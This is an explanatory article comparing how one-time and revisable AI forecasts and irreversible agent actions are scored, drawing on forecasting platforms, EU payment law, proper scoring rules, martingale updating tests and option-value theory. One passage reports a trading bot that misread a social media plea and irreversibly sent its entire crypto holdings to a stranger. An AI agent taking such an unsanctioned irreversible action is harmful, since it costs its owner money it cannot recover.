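# Scoring AI Decisions That Cannot Be Revised, Compared with Judgments Kept Open to Revision

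## When a judgment is made, closed and checked

People who use AI systems to estimate risks or act on their behalf need some way to score the results. They can score a *fixed forecast*, which the system gives once, by comparing the answer as it stood at that moment with what happened. They can also score a *revisable forecast*, which the system may change as news comes in, until the question closes or the outcome becomes known. In that case, they score either the series of answers or the last one. Actions also differ in whether they can be revised. For example, an agent can keep rewriting a draft contract, but it cannot unsend a payment.

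The two methods measure overlapping but different abilities, and they can rank the same systems differently. To see why, it helps to name the dates when a judgment is made, closed and checked, and to have a way of turning a probability into a score. Most of these terms and scoring methods come from forecasting tournaments, in which participants state probabilities for future events and organisers later score them.

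### The dates of a forecasting question

Metaculus is an online platform that collects probabilities from the public and scores them. Under its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, a question writer provides an open date, when the platform starts to accept predictions; a close date, after which nobody can update them; and a resolution date, when the writer expects it to be certain whether the event has happened. The close must come at least an hour before the resolution and can come much earlier.

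Suppose a question asks whether the unemployment rate that a government publishes on 3 April will exceed 4.5%. The question opens on 1 March, and on 5 March an AI system reads the recent figures and submits 30%. If the rules allow one submission per system, 5 March is the *commitment time*, after which the forecast can no longer change. If the rules allow revision, the system might move to 40% after a weak hiring report on 20 March, and its commitment time is when the question closes. For a scheduled release, the guidelines put the close immediately before publication. An organiser could instead stop taking answers on 10 March, making this an *early-closing question*. The system could still revise for a few days, but it would have to commit more than three weeks before the figure appeared. On 3 April the government publishes the number and the question reaches *resolution*, when the outcome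 is known and a forecast can be scored. Feedback comes last, when the score reaches the system or, more often, the people who train it.

Nobody knows the exact time of a rocket launch in advance, so Metaculus lets a question's author specify that the question closes retroactively, at some suitable time before the launch began. It permits this only where the timing has no bearing on the outcome. According to Metaculus's general FAQ, the listed resolution date is often an approximation. On a question such as when humans will first land on Mars, the platform may award points some time after the landing, once the evidence is conclusive. An election question may resolve when the result is first called, so that forecasters get prompt feedback, and then resolve again if the final count disagrees. Some questions never produce a score because the facts stay unclear or an assumption behind the question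 fails. Others resolve within days. The first question listed in a Metaculus dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, began on 4 February 2025 and resolved on 11 February.

### The dates of a payment

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a bank account. Suppose a company asks its agent to pay a supplier's invoice for €2,000. The decision opens when the request arrives. Until the agent submits the payment order, it can compare the invoice with earlier ones, ask a person to confirm, or do nothing.

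The law then sets the commitment time fairly exactly. Under the payment services directive of the European Union (2025), Directive 2015/2366 in its consolidated text, a payer cannot revoke an ordinary payment order once the payer's bank has received it, unless the bank agrees. A payer who schedules the payment for a later day can still cancel until the end of the business day before. The same €2,000 to the same supplier is therefore final at once or open for a week, depending on a date field. Scheduling preserves what economists call option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. (A replacement for these rules is on its way, but Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* puts its application 21 months after entry into force.)

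The time of resolution is harder to identify. The money normally reaches the payee's bank by the end of the next business day, but its arrival does not show whether the agent paid the right party. That becomes clear when the supplier complains or an accountant reconciles the books. The directive gives a customer up to 13 months after the debit to report an unauthorised or incorrectly executed payment, apparently to allow for errors that stay hidden for a long time. Reporting a payment does not guarantee that it can be reversed, however. If the agent typed a wrong account number and the bank followed it, the payment counts as correctly executed under the directive, and the bank only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the funds.

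Faster payment systems shorten the time before the money arrives but leave the rest of this sequence much as it was. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) provides for euro transfers that reach the payee within seconds, at any hour. Because the payer may be unable to get the money back, it also requires the bank to check the payee's name against the account number before the payer authorises the transfer. According to the ECB's *Instant Payments Regulation* page, banks in the euro area have had to let customers send instant payments and offer the name check since 9 October 2025. The check gives the agent evidence ("match", "close match" or "no match") at the last moment when it can still be useful. In the United States, eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022) requires the payee's bank to pay immediately after accepting an order through the central bank's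 instant service. It gives the sending bank 60 calendar days after notice to report an unauthorised or erroneously executed order.

A transfer on a blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies, has no such procedure. In February 2026 a trading bot named Lobstar Wilde misread a social media plea for a small donation and sent a stranger its entire holdings of a joke cryptocurrency. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts their value at $441,000. ForkLog (2026) reported that the bot's creator gave it the wallet on 20 February and that the bot announced the mistake in a public post on 22 February, saying it had meant to send four dollars. The transfer was final, but the mistake was known within two days.

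### Changing the answer, looking ahead, and waiting for the result

The bot's case shows how easily people can confuse three properties of a judgment: whether the answer may still change; how far ahead of the outcome the system gives it, which forecasters call the lead time; and the *feedback delay*, the time between a decision and reliable knowledge of how it turned out. Final decisions don't always have long lead times or late results, and revisable judgments aren't always corrected quickly.

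| Judgment | Can it still change? | Lead time | Feedback delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast of a jobs figure, submitted a minute before release | No | A minute | A minute |
| Bank transfer to a wrong account, found at the yearly audit | No | A day or less | Up to a year |
| Forecast of tomorrow's rainfall, updated hourly | Yes | A day, shrinking | A day or less |
| Forecast in 2026 of whether a new person will walk on the Moon before 2030 | Yes | Up to several years, shrinking | Up to several years |

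The transfer in the second row shows why lead time and feedback delay need separate names. The money went astray within a day, but nobody knew for months. During that time, a developer could not have trained the agent on the result, although the outcome already existed. The Moon forecast has a different difficulty. A good forecaster will respond to news of delays and test flights, but none of that news is the outcome, so a system can revise its forecast many times without learning whether it was right.

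Researchers also deliberately separate a question's lead time from the wait for its score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) write in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the most trustworthy way to test a forecaster is to ask it unresolved questions and score it once they resolve, which can take months or years. The usual substitute is a *backtest*, in which the system sees only information from before some past date and answers questions about what happened afterwards. A forecast with a lead time of a year can then be scored in seconds. This works only if the system has no knowledge from after the chosen date, and Paleka and colleagues argue that this condition often fails in ways that are hard to notice.

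### Turning a probability into a score

The scorer also needs a rule that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. Some rules reward forecasters for giving probabilities they do not believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example in which the question is whether a fair die will show a six, and the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The honest answer, about 17%, scores 0.72 on average, while an answer of 5% scores 0.80. The best strategy under this rule is to answer 0%, which would score 0.83 on average.

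Under a *proper scoring rule* a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the rule as a penalty S, so that lower is better. If Q is the forecaster's actual belief and P is any forecast they might report, the rule is proper when

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q),

where each side is the penalty that the forecaster expects, given belief Q, for reporting the first item in the bracket. It is strictly proper when the two sides are equal only if P is the same as Q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state the same idea for scores where higher is better, and add that such rules encourage careful assessments as well as honest ones. Both conventions are in use, so a reader of any results table has to check which way the numbers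 run.

The *Brier score* comes from a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". It is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecast of 80%:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- it does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The *log score* uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and takes its negative natural logarithm. For the same forecast:

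- the event happens: −ln(0.8) ≈ 0.22
- it does not happen: −ln(0.2) ≈ 1.61

Metaculus leaves out the minus sign, so that its log scores run upwards towards zero.

A line of algebra shows that the Brier score is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 80% and says so expects a score of 0.16, and saying 90% or 70% raises that to 0.17. The second term is the uncertainty that remains given what the forecaster knows, regardless of what they report. It is largest, at 0.25, when the event seems 50% likely. A forecaster with good grounds for 95% expects a score below 0.05. Since evidence usually accumulates as an event comes closer, a late forecast tends to score better than an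 early one, even when the same forecaster makes both with equal skill.

The Brier and log scores diverge for forecasts near 0% or 100%. A Brier penalty can never exceed 1. Under the log score, moving from 99% to 99.9% reduces the penalty by 0.009 if the event happens and increases it by 2.3 if it does not, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Metaculus avoids infinite penalties by restricting answers on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scoring rules will rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule can also decide who wins.

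### What a fixed answer tests and what a revisable one adds

Propriety is defined for a forecast made at a given moment. An organiser still has to choose which abilities to measure by using either a spot score, which counts only the forecast standing at one specified moment, or a time-averaged score, which weights every forecast by how long it stood.

Suppose two systems forecast the same question, which stays open for a month. The first reads the background carefully, answers 70%, and never revises its answer. The second answers 50% on the opening day, searches the news every morning, and has reached 95% by the close. The event happens. The first system has the better Brier score on opening answers (0.09 against 0.25, where lower is better), but the second has the better score at the close (0.0025 against 0.09). One question is not enough to show which system is better, but the same reversal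 could persist over a thousand questions if the systems kept to these habits, and both rankings would be correct.

A fixed answer tests how well a system judges the information available when it commits. A revisable answer also tests whether the system detects that something has changed, finds the relevant report, and moves its probability by the right amount. A good final score on a revisable answer does not show which of these abilities produced it. A system with a good score may weigh evidence poorly but have a good search tool, or its owner may have paid to run it thirty times instead of once. Fixed answers can also depend on search, since a system may look things up before it commits. To compare judgment alone, an evaluator has to give every system the same documents at the same moment.

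How much weight to put on each ability depends on the use. A surgeon deciding whether to remove an organ can order more tests first, but a scan that arrives the day after the operation cannot improve the decision. An agent that deletes a company's only copy of a database is in the same position. A fixed forecast is the closer model for such decisions, and an average that includes later corrections would give credit for insight that came too late to help. A risk dashboard, which might show the probability that each of a bank's borrowers will default, is closer to a revisable forecast. Its users want estimates that reflect new events, and a system that gave an excellent estimate in January but ignored a profit warning in March would serve them badly. Even so, when someone uses the dashboard to refuse a loan, only the estimate shown at the time matters for that decision.

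## Scoring theory: one fixed forecast against a series of revisions

An organiser who lets forecasters revise ends up with a record of probabilities for each one, and has to turn that record into a single number. Let p(t) be the forecast standing at time t, y the outcome (1 or 0), and S a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. For a question that opens at time 0 and has its scheduled close at time T, there are three common choices:

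- spot score: S(p(s), y), for one moment s announced in advance
- time-averaged score: (1/T) × ∫ S(p(t), y) dt, from 0 to T
- last-forecast score: S(p(T), y)

Each is a weighted average of the scores the forecaster would have earned moment by moment, and they differ only in the weights. (The time average is also what a spot score would come to, on average, if the organiser drew s at random.)

### What each score rewards

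An early spot score rewards only the initial judgment, so the forecaster can stop work after the scoring date. A time average also rewards quick revision, because an outdated forecast worsens the average each day it is left unchanged.

Scoring only the last forecast rewards waiting. A forecaster who submits nothing until the final hour can expect the same score as one who published excellent forecasts for months, while doing less work and revealing nothing to rivals. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) notes that people often judge election models by the forecast published on the morning of the vote, when the answer is a day away and the forecast has lost most of its use. Last-forecast scoring can also make a crowd's forecasts look more accurate. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion under *exploring metaculus community predictions*, one participant put the Metaculus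 community's Brier score at 0.126 when averaged over all times, and pointed out that the site's default, which scores the forecast standing at resolution, gives a lower (better) figure.

Scoring only a final report still makes sense when nobody will act before the deadline. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) models an analyst who must spend effort in every period to search for evidence, as when checking a company's books before an acquisition, and who can hide what the search turns up. The paper looks for the reward scheme that keeps the analyst searching longest. A single report at the end does as well as any scheme with earlier reports if a finding settles the question completely, or if only one kind of finding is possible (red flags but no green ones). When findings can point either way and none is conclusive, the best scheme may need rewards that vary over time.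 The model assumes a client who needs one answer on one date, so it doesn't cover someone who consults the forecast every week.

Metaculus uses time averages. Its FAQ gives the example of a question that is open for five days and resolves Yes. The forecaster skips day 1, says 40% on day 2 and 70% on day 3, does nothing on day 4, and says 80% on day 5. The platform's Baseline score is a rescaled log score, 100 × (log₂ P + 1), where P is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% therefore scores 0, and certainty in the right answer scores 100.

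| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing forecast | none | 40% | 70% | 70% | 80% | |
| Baseline score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 | +27 |

The same record would score −32 under a spot score taken on day 2 and +68 under a last-forecast score. Day 4 counts even though the forecaster did nothing that day, because a forecast stands until the forecaster changes it. Day 1 counts as zero, so anyone who expects to beat a coin flip benefits from starting as early as possible. Metaculus also tracks *coverage*, the share of the time a question is open during which the forecaster has a prediction standing, which is 80% here.

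Filling the gap with a zero works only because zero is a mediocre result on this scale. A Brier score of zero is perfect, so an organiser who averages Brier scores has to fill gaps with something else, such as the crowd's score for the same day. Otherwise, forecasters will do best by not forecasting.

### Why an early resolution must not change the weights

Many questions can resolve early in only one direction. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve Yes on any day but No only in 2030. Suppose the platform averaged scores up to the day of resolution. The opening forecasts would make up the entire average if a landing came soon after the question opened, but only a small part of an average over several years if no landing came. Opening forecasts would therefore count heavily only when the answer was Yes, and a forecaster would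 gain by starting near 100% and coming down later.

To prevent this, Metaculus always averages scores up to the scheduled close and enters zeros for the days after an early resolution. Its FAQ suggests treating each day as a separate question with a weight fixed in advance. The expected total is then a sum of daily terms, each of which is best when that day's forecast is honest. The argument fails if the weights depend on the outcome.

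An earlier version of the Metaculus FAQ gives the arithmetic for an employee, Alex, who faces a performance review this week. Alex sees a 20% chance of failing it and being fired on the spot, and otherwise a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast of being fired this year is 20% + 80% × 5% = 24% in the first week and 5% for the other 51. A gaming strategy is to say 99% in the first week and 5% after that. The expected Baseline scores are:

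| Averaging period | Honest | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Up to resolution | +36 | +68 |
| Up to the scheduled close, with zeros after resolution | +56 | +48 |

Almost all of the gain from gaming comes from the 20% of cases in which Alex loses the job at once. If the average stops at the job loss, it covers only the first week, and a forecast of 99% scores +99 while the honest forecast of 24% scores −106. If the remaining 51 weeks are included as zeros, the two forecasts score about +2 and −2.

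Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that several public platforms, among them Good Judgment Open, had this flaw. In their example an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves No after a year. A forecaster who opens with x, and switches to 0% after the two weeks, expects a Brier penalty of

0.1 × (1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × x².

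The factor 2/52 applies only to the cases that end in No, where the opening forecast covers just two weeks of a full year. For someone who believes the probability is 10%, the penalty is smallest at x = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or about 74%. A last-forecast score is even easier to exploit if "last" means the forecast standing when the question resolves. In the same example, a forecaster who says 100% for two weeks and 0% from then on gets a perfect score whatever happens.

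It is harder to say how much this has distorted real forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen show one question, on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by a certain date, where the crowd's early probabilities look too high, as the rule would encourage. They also quote a highly ranked forecaster writing about a question that could resolve negatively only years later. He said he would probably not care about his predictions by then. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that most people exploit the rule deliberately, but forecasters who treat scores as feedback could drift the same way without noticing, and training a model on those scores could presumably have the same effect. The company behind Good Judgment Open told them it already knew of the flaw. It said it had raised the problem with IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that sponsored an earlier tournament, but other participants voted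 against a correction. The company's in-house platform uses a proper rule.

The remedy makes scores harder to understand. A forecaster who correctly predicted an early event gets a small score for it, which confuses enough newcomers that Metaculus has an FAQ entry about it. The terminology is also confusing, because Metaculus calls the zeros "score truncation", while Sempere and Lawsen use "truncate" for the opposite practice of cutting the average short. Fixed weights also protect only the score on each question. They don't correct the bias that Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found in sets of questions where only some have resolved.

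### A good opening against good revisions

A question with a fixed resolution date avoids these problems, but the choice of score can still determine which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose a question opens on day 0 and resolves on day 10. On day 0 the true probability of the event, given everything anyone could know, is 0.6. On day 5 news moves it to 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chance. Forecaster A says 0.6 on day 0 and never revises. Forecaster B starts at 0.75, which is too high, but correctly revises to 0.9 or 0.3 when the news arrives.

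With q as the true probability and p as the forecast, the earlier formula (p − q)² + q(1 − q) gives these expected Brier scores on day 0:

- A: 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- B: 0.15² + 0.24 = 0.2625

After the news, B's forecast is exactly right, so only the remaining uncertainty contributes to its score. That is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 after good news and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 after bad news, or 0.15 on average. A's forecast is off by 0.3 in either case, which adds 0.09 to each figure. A's average is therefore still 0.24, as it must be, because a forecast that never changes gets the same score every day. B's average over the ten days is (5 × 0.2625 + 5 × 0.15) / 10, or about 0.206.

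| Score | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot score on day 0 | 0.24 | 0.2625 | A |
| Time average over ten days | 0.24 | 0.206 | B |
| Last forecast | 0.24 | 0.15 | B |

The time average still reflects B's bad opening. A forecaster who opened at 0.6 and then followed the news would average 0.195, so the opening error adds about 0.011 to B's average. This is a smaller error than A's failure to revise, but the difference depends on when the question closes. If the organiser had closed it at the end of day 6, B would have had five bad days and only one good one, and A would have won by 0.24 to 0.244. With a close at the end of day 7, B wins by 0.23 to 0.24. A and B tie when the news arrives four fifths of the way through a question's life. Two organisers who use the same time-averaged rule can therefore rank the same forecasters differently because one keeps questions open a day longer.

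A single question would be a poor guide to these expected scores. The event happens 60% of the time, and whenever it does, B's inflated opening forecast scores better than A's honest one (0.0625 against 0.16). The expected difference on day 0 is 0.0225 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.147, so it would take around 170 independent questions of this kind for the expected difference to be twice the standard error of the observed average.

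### Checking revisions before the outcome is known

The example also includes a way to test revisions without knowing the outcome. A forecaster who starts at 0.6 and follows the news moves up or down by 0.3, which is 0.09 when squared. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), falls on average from 0.24 to 0.15, which is also a change of 0.09. The two amounts are equal because of a general rule.

Let p be today's forecast and p′ tomorrow's. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

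(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The first term on the left is the squared movement, and the square bracket is the fall in uncertainty. A rational forecaster cannot expect tomorrow's forecast to be higher or lower than today's, because anyone who expected to say 70% tomorrow would have reason to say it now. The average of p′ is therefore p, which makes the sequence of forecasts a martingale. The right-hand side is then zero on average, so the expected squared movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Summing the equation over days extends this result to any period.

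Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned this equality into a statistical test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. The tester needs only the forecasts and doesn't have to know what news arrived, what it should have meant, or how the question ended. For every revision, the tester subtracts the fall in uncertainty from the squared movement. If the average difference over many revisions is too far from zero for chance to explain, the forecaster is not updating rationally. A positive average points to over-reaction or forgetting earlier evidence, and a negative one to under-reaction or clinging to an earlier view.

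Forecaster B fails the test. B moves from 0.75 to either 0.9 or 0.3, for an average squared movement of 0.1125, while uncertainty falls only from 0.1875 to 0.15. That movement is three times what the fall in uncertainty justifies. Someone who collected B's revisions on many such questions could detect this on day 5, before any of the questions had resolved. It happens because B's opening forecast is too high, so the news lowers it by more than it raises it.

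For a question followed until its answer is certain, the expected total movement equals the initial uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the chance of getting two heads in two tosses of a fair coin, which begins at 25%. If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or 0%, for a total movement of 5/16. If it is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and stays there, for a total of 1/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75. This limits how much a rational forecaster can plausibly go back and forth. Starting from 50%, the total should average 0.25, and they show that it will exceed about 2.07 less than 5% of the time. Six swings between 20% and 80% total 2.16, so even one such record would be suspicious.

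Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty warranted. People who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others, which suggests a stable habit. Random error in the reports also inflates movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that it would have to be implausibly large to account for the 20%. Someone who thought an event had a 50% chance would have to report numbers scattered across a range almost 50 percentage points wide.

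He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) later applied the same principle to language models in *Martingale Score*. They used a second model to identify the belief a model expressed at the start and end of its reasoning, then checked whether the starting belief predicted the change. It usually did. Models that leaned towards an answer tended to lean further by the end, on forecasting questions, contested opinions and predictions of whether a conference would accept a paper. The researchers call this belief entrenchment. On the forecasting questions, where outcomes were available, stronger entrenchment went with worse Brier scores, so the measure seems to carry some information about accuracy.

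Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite error. They had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose successive batches of experiments from chemical and biological datasets, and gave them the results of each batch before they chose the next. All five updated too much on new data, and the first update was about three times as large as later ones. The two findings may differ because in many of He and colleagues' tests a model was mostly reasoning from information it already had, whereas Akke and colleagues kept supplying new measurements.

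Akke and colleagues also correct for noise in the measurement of belief. If one reading of the model's belief is too high by chance, the next will probably be lower, and the model will appear to have over-corrected although its belief never changed. Even a perfectly rational system therefore fails the uncorrected test. Akke and colleagues still found over-reaction after the correction. Independent noise of this kind would have pushed He and colleagues' results away from entrenchment, so it is unlikely to have caused the entrenchment they found.

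### What the test misses

Forecaster A passes the test because A's forecast never moves and A's uncertainty never falls, so both sides of the equation are zero. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a person who ignores some of the news satisfies the rule as well as one who reads all of it, because the first person's forecasts are rational for someone with less information. The test therefore detects B's error but not A's, although A's worsens the score more over the ten days. It can also pass a forecaster who updates correctly on the wrong source, such as polls for a different election. Adding the final outcome to the record as a last "forecast" of 0% or 100% exposes some of these cases, but once the outcome is known, ordinary scoring is possible too.

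Revisions that start from exactly 50% always pass the test, because 2p − 1 is then zero. The test would therefore miss someone who moved from 50% to 75% on every question, whatever the news, even though that is plainly irrational. Opposite errors can also cancel. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, so a set of questions with both kinds of news could produce an average that hides both errors. Splitting the revisions by stage or by size of news would help, if there are enough of them.

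Conversely, a well-calibrated forecaster can still fail the movement test. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster who reports only what the latest evidence implies and forgets everything before it. Events that this person calls 75% likely happen 75% of the time, but the forecasts keep swinging forever without becoming more certain, which the movement test detects at once.

It can also separate forecasters whom a time average treats as equal. Beuoy's example is a basketball game that the home team wins, with two modellers who give a probability at the start of each quarter:

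| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 80% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 0.145 |
| Alice | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0.145 |

The averages are equal because they are taken over the same four numbers in a different order. But Bob's squared movements add up to 0.18 with no net fall in uncertainty, while Alice's add up to 0.09, which matches her fall in uncertainty. One game is too little to judge either of them by, but a season of such records would be evidence against Bob.

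Beuoy's own solution is to have the two models bet against each other each quarter, with stakes set by the Kelly criterion, a formula that sizes bets to make a bankroll grow as fast as possible. Bob and Alice start with $50 each, and Bob loses $9.45. Because they agree on 80% in the last quarter, their bets are effectively settled by then, and the result would be the same if the home team lost. In Beuoy's simulations, this method was generally better than average Brier or log scores at telling a correct model from an incorrect one. However, it only compares the models with each other, so the winner may still not be worth consulting.

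### Serving readers and finding good judges

An organiser who wants to publish useful probabilities and identify good forecasters may need more than one score. In an essay on the trade-offs behind its scoring system, Metaculus says it uses time averages because they encourage updates, which serves readers who want accurate forecasts in real time. It accepts that time averages make superior judgment harder to measure. Someone who makes an excellent forecast but doesn't have time to return to the question may get a poor score.

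The essay's first proposal uses the *hidden period*, the time at the start of many questions when forecasters cannot see the community's prediction. Metaculus hides the prediction because the crowd usually beats most of its members, so forecasters could earn a decent score by copying it. A separate leaderboard could count only each person's last forecast before the hidden period ended. This would reward independent judgment without requiring anyone to follow the news for months. It would also remove the reward for seeking out stale questions, where the crowd has not caught up with events. However, forecasters would often have to act quickly, because the hidden period lasts two or three days by default, though it can run to weeks in tournaments. Under the default, a forecaster who finds the question on day 4 is too late.

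Another proposal is to score the forecast standing when 10% of a question's duration has passed. On a year-long question, this gives people more than a month to do their research. By then, however, the crowd's forecast may be visible, and a copied forecast would score the same as a considered one. The fixed percentage also gives people far less time on short questions, with only one day on a ten-day question. For A and B, this rule would score the forecasts on day 1 and rank A first, even though A failed to respond to the news on day 5.

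Both proposals would feed a leaderboard based on average scores, and Metaculus worries that people who care about their average would avoid questions on which they expected to do less well. It suggests either letting forecasters declare, irrevocably and before their first prediction, whether a question counts towards their average, or weighting each question by how long the person's forecast stood. Under an unweighted average, someone with +20 on each of 40 questions who joins another halfway through, and does equally well from there, gets +10 on it, and their average falls to 19.8. If the new question counts as only half a question, the average stays at 20. Metaculus concedes that each of these ideas makes the system harder to understand.

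It has since added spot scores to its rules. By default, these score the forecast standing when the community's prediction becomes visible, much as in the first proposal. Some questions also give the hidden period extra weight when calculating coverage. If that weight is 50%, a person who first forecasts after the community's prediction appears can reach at most 50% coverage, however short the hidden period was. On a 300-day question with three hidden days, those three days would count for as much as the other 297. Coverage shows only that a forecast was standing, so this weighting encourages people to forecast early without testing whether their forecasts are good.

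## Decision theory: choices that cannot be undone

A forecaster who says 60% on Monday can say 30% on Friday and lose only some score for the days in between, but an agent that acted on the 60% may be unable to undo the action. Whether the agent was right to act depends on the probability, the stakes, and what it could have learned by waiting. In the 1970s, economists debating land development worked out how to value that chance to learn.

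### What waiting is worth

Suppose an irreversible act gains 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 100 otherwise. The expected value of acting now is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. Suppose the agent can also give up 5 to wait until it knows whether the act would succeed. It will then act only if the act would succeed, so the expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 5 = 55.

An analyst who considers only "now or never" would compare 20 with 0 and approve the act. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed why this is a mistake when the act is irreversible, and the economist Claude Henry reached the same conclusion that year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with a tract of land that someone can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Developing it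 in the first period settles the second as well. Preserving it leaves the choice open until the second period, when the benefits are known. The option value of preserving the land is

E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]),

where B₀ and B₁ are the second-period benefits of preserving and developing, and E is the average over what might turn out to be true. The left-hand term is what a person gets by learning first and then picking the better option. The right-hand term is what they get by picking whichever option is better on average. In the example, these are 60 and 20, so the option value is 40. It can never be negative, because a person who learns something can always ignore it, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. Fisher concedes that using averages may seem irrational, but says that generations of analysts, himself included, have done it.

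Financial economists use "option value" for a slightly different quantity. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes the value of learning while waiting, which is 40 here, from the net value of being able to wait, which is 55 − 20 = 35. Fisher had argued that the two were equivalent, but they differ here because waiting reduces the payoff by 5. The 40 is the largest reduction an agent should accept in order to wait, and the 35 is its gain after the actual reduction.

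The option to wait raises the probability of success, p, needed to justify acting at once from 50% to 95%. This is because waiting costs 5 for certain but avoids a loss of 100 with probability 1 − p. If p is below 5%, waiting is not worth its cost either. Waiting is still worth 45 if it produces a signal that is right only 90% of the time. In this example, the signal has to be right more than 65% of the time to justify the delay.

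Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found that subjects behaved much as Henry predicted, taking less irreversible positions when they expected more information before a later choice. This may not always be the best policy when the choice is one of degree, such as how much of the land to develop. Several economists derived conditions under which better information could justify a larger irreversible commitment. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the effect often holds when those conditions fail, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

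The argument for waiting also requires that the act be irreversible and that the information arrive even if the agent doesn't act. Suppose the agent could act now, learn the answer anyway, and reverse a bad result for a fee k. Acting now would be worth 60 − 0.4k, which beats waiting if k is below 12.5. The agent pays the fee only after a bad result, whereas waiting always lowers its payoff. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers the case in which only an irreversible commitment produces new information, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. The reason to wait can then disappear. In the example here, an agent that waited and learned nothing would end up with 15 instead of 20.

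### What to compare a choice with

An evaluator can compare a committed choice with the best choice given the information available at the time, or with the best choice in hindsight. Suppose an agent that cannot wait acts on a 60% chance of success and loses 100. By the first standard it made no mistake, because acting had an expected value of 20 and declining had a value of 0. By the hindsight standard it fell short by 100, because declining would have avoided the loss.

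Over many decisions of the same kind, the two standards produce the same ranking. With hindsight, an agent would act in exactly the 60% of cases that succeed, for an average of 60. If waiting is possible, the shortfalls are:

| Policy | Average result | Shortfall from the best policy available | Average shortfall from hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 20 | 35 | 40 |
| Never act | 0 | 55 | 60 |
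| Wait, then decide | 55 | 0 | 5 |

The last two columns always differ by 5, so both rank the policies the same way. The 40 in the first row is also the option value from Fisher's formula. If waiting were impossible, even a perfect decision maker would fall short of hindsight by 40 on average, so an evaluator shouldn't read the whole shortfall as bad judgment. The evaluator also can't compare hindsight shortfalls between agents that faced different decisions, because the unavoidable part will differ.

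In a single case the standards can easily conflict. Suppose an agent that acts at once scores 5 more than one that waits if the act succeeds, and 95 less if it fails. If the act succeeds 60% of the time, about eight cases are enough for the average advantage of waiting to be twice its standard error. If it succeeds 94% of the time, waiting is still the better policy, but by only 1 per case, and reaching the same threshold takes more than 2,000 cases. Over ten decisions at that success rate, the agent that acts at once would come out ahead more than half the time, because none of its acts would have failed yet.

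In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) argue that a decision should be judged by the information available when it was made, because information that emerged later could not have improved it. They tested whether people follow this principle, telling their subjects everything the decision maker had known.

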